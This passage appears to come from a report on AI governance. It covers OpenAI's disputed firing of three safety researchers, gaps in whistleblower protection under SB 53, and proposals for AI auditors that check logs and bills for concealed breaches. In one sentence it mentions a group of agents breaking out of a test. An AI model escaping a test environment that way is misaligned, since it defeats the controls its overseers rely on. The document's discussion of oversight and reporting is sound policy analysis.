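On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three dismissed employees had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say publicly what information was involved. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company also sent staff an internal memo.

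The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said they had followed the working norms of the time. They denied being the source of a leak to the press, and said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from the material he shared.

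The public evidence does not settle who is right, and neither side describes a concealed breach like the one in the example, but the dispute still matters for detecting one. According to the letter, people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else", and their colleagues can no longer tell what is allowed. If so, an employee who notices something odd may hesitate to ask an outside expert about it, even if OpenAI's account of the three dismissals is accurate. A company can have good reasons to punish leaks, but it then needs to tell staff precisely what they may share and with whom.

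SB 53 does not solve this problem. Its list of people to whom covered employees can safely report does not include outside evaluators such as METR, and LawAI adds that the evaluators themselves have no protection. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on a model in place until independent oversight existed.

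### Could AI systems notice the breach?

An AI system could make the comparison that the division of labour prevents. Given access to the cluster's logs, the electricity bills and the company's official report, it could check whether they agree, without reading anyone's messages. Baker and colleagues discuss AI auditors that design new tests as they work. Unlike a human inspector, such an auditor could have its memory wiped of trade secrets afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a similar system that would examine sensitive data and release only a harmless final result, and estimates that it could be ready in one to four years.

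These are proposals, and no developer appears to have reported an AI system detecting a breach of this kind by its staff. In 2025 Baker and colleagues doubted whether agents were capable and reliable enough. AI has become much better at coding since then, so capability is less of an obstacle, but reliability is harder to assume after a group of agents broke out of a test.

Monitoring staff directly is riskier than monitoring records, because a system that reads everyone's messages to look for breaches could also identify someone planning to report one. Koivula and Koch advise potential whistleblowers to research their options on personal devices, because employers may monitor work email. A developer could reduce this risk by limiting the system to logs and accounts and sending its alerts to independent directors.

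Baker and colleagues also suggest that governments could require AI engineers, meaning models that do engineering work, to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. This would partly replace the human witnesses lost to automation. Anyone involved in removing the behaviour would also become a possible witness. But like the operator, a model can recognise a breach only if it has access to the cap and the reported total, and the executives who ordered the run may control the information it receives.
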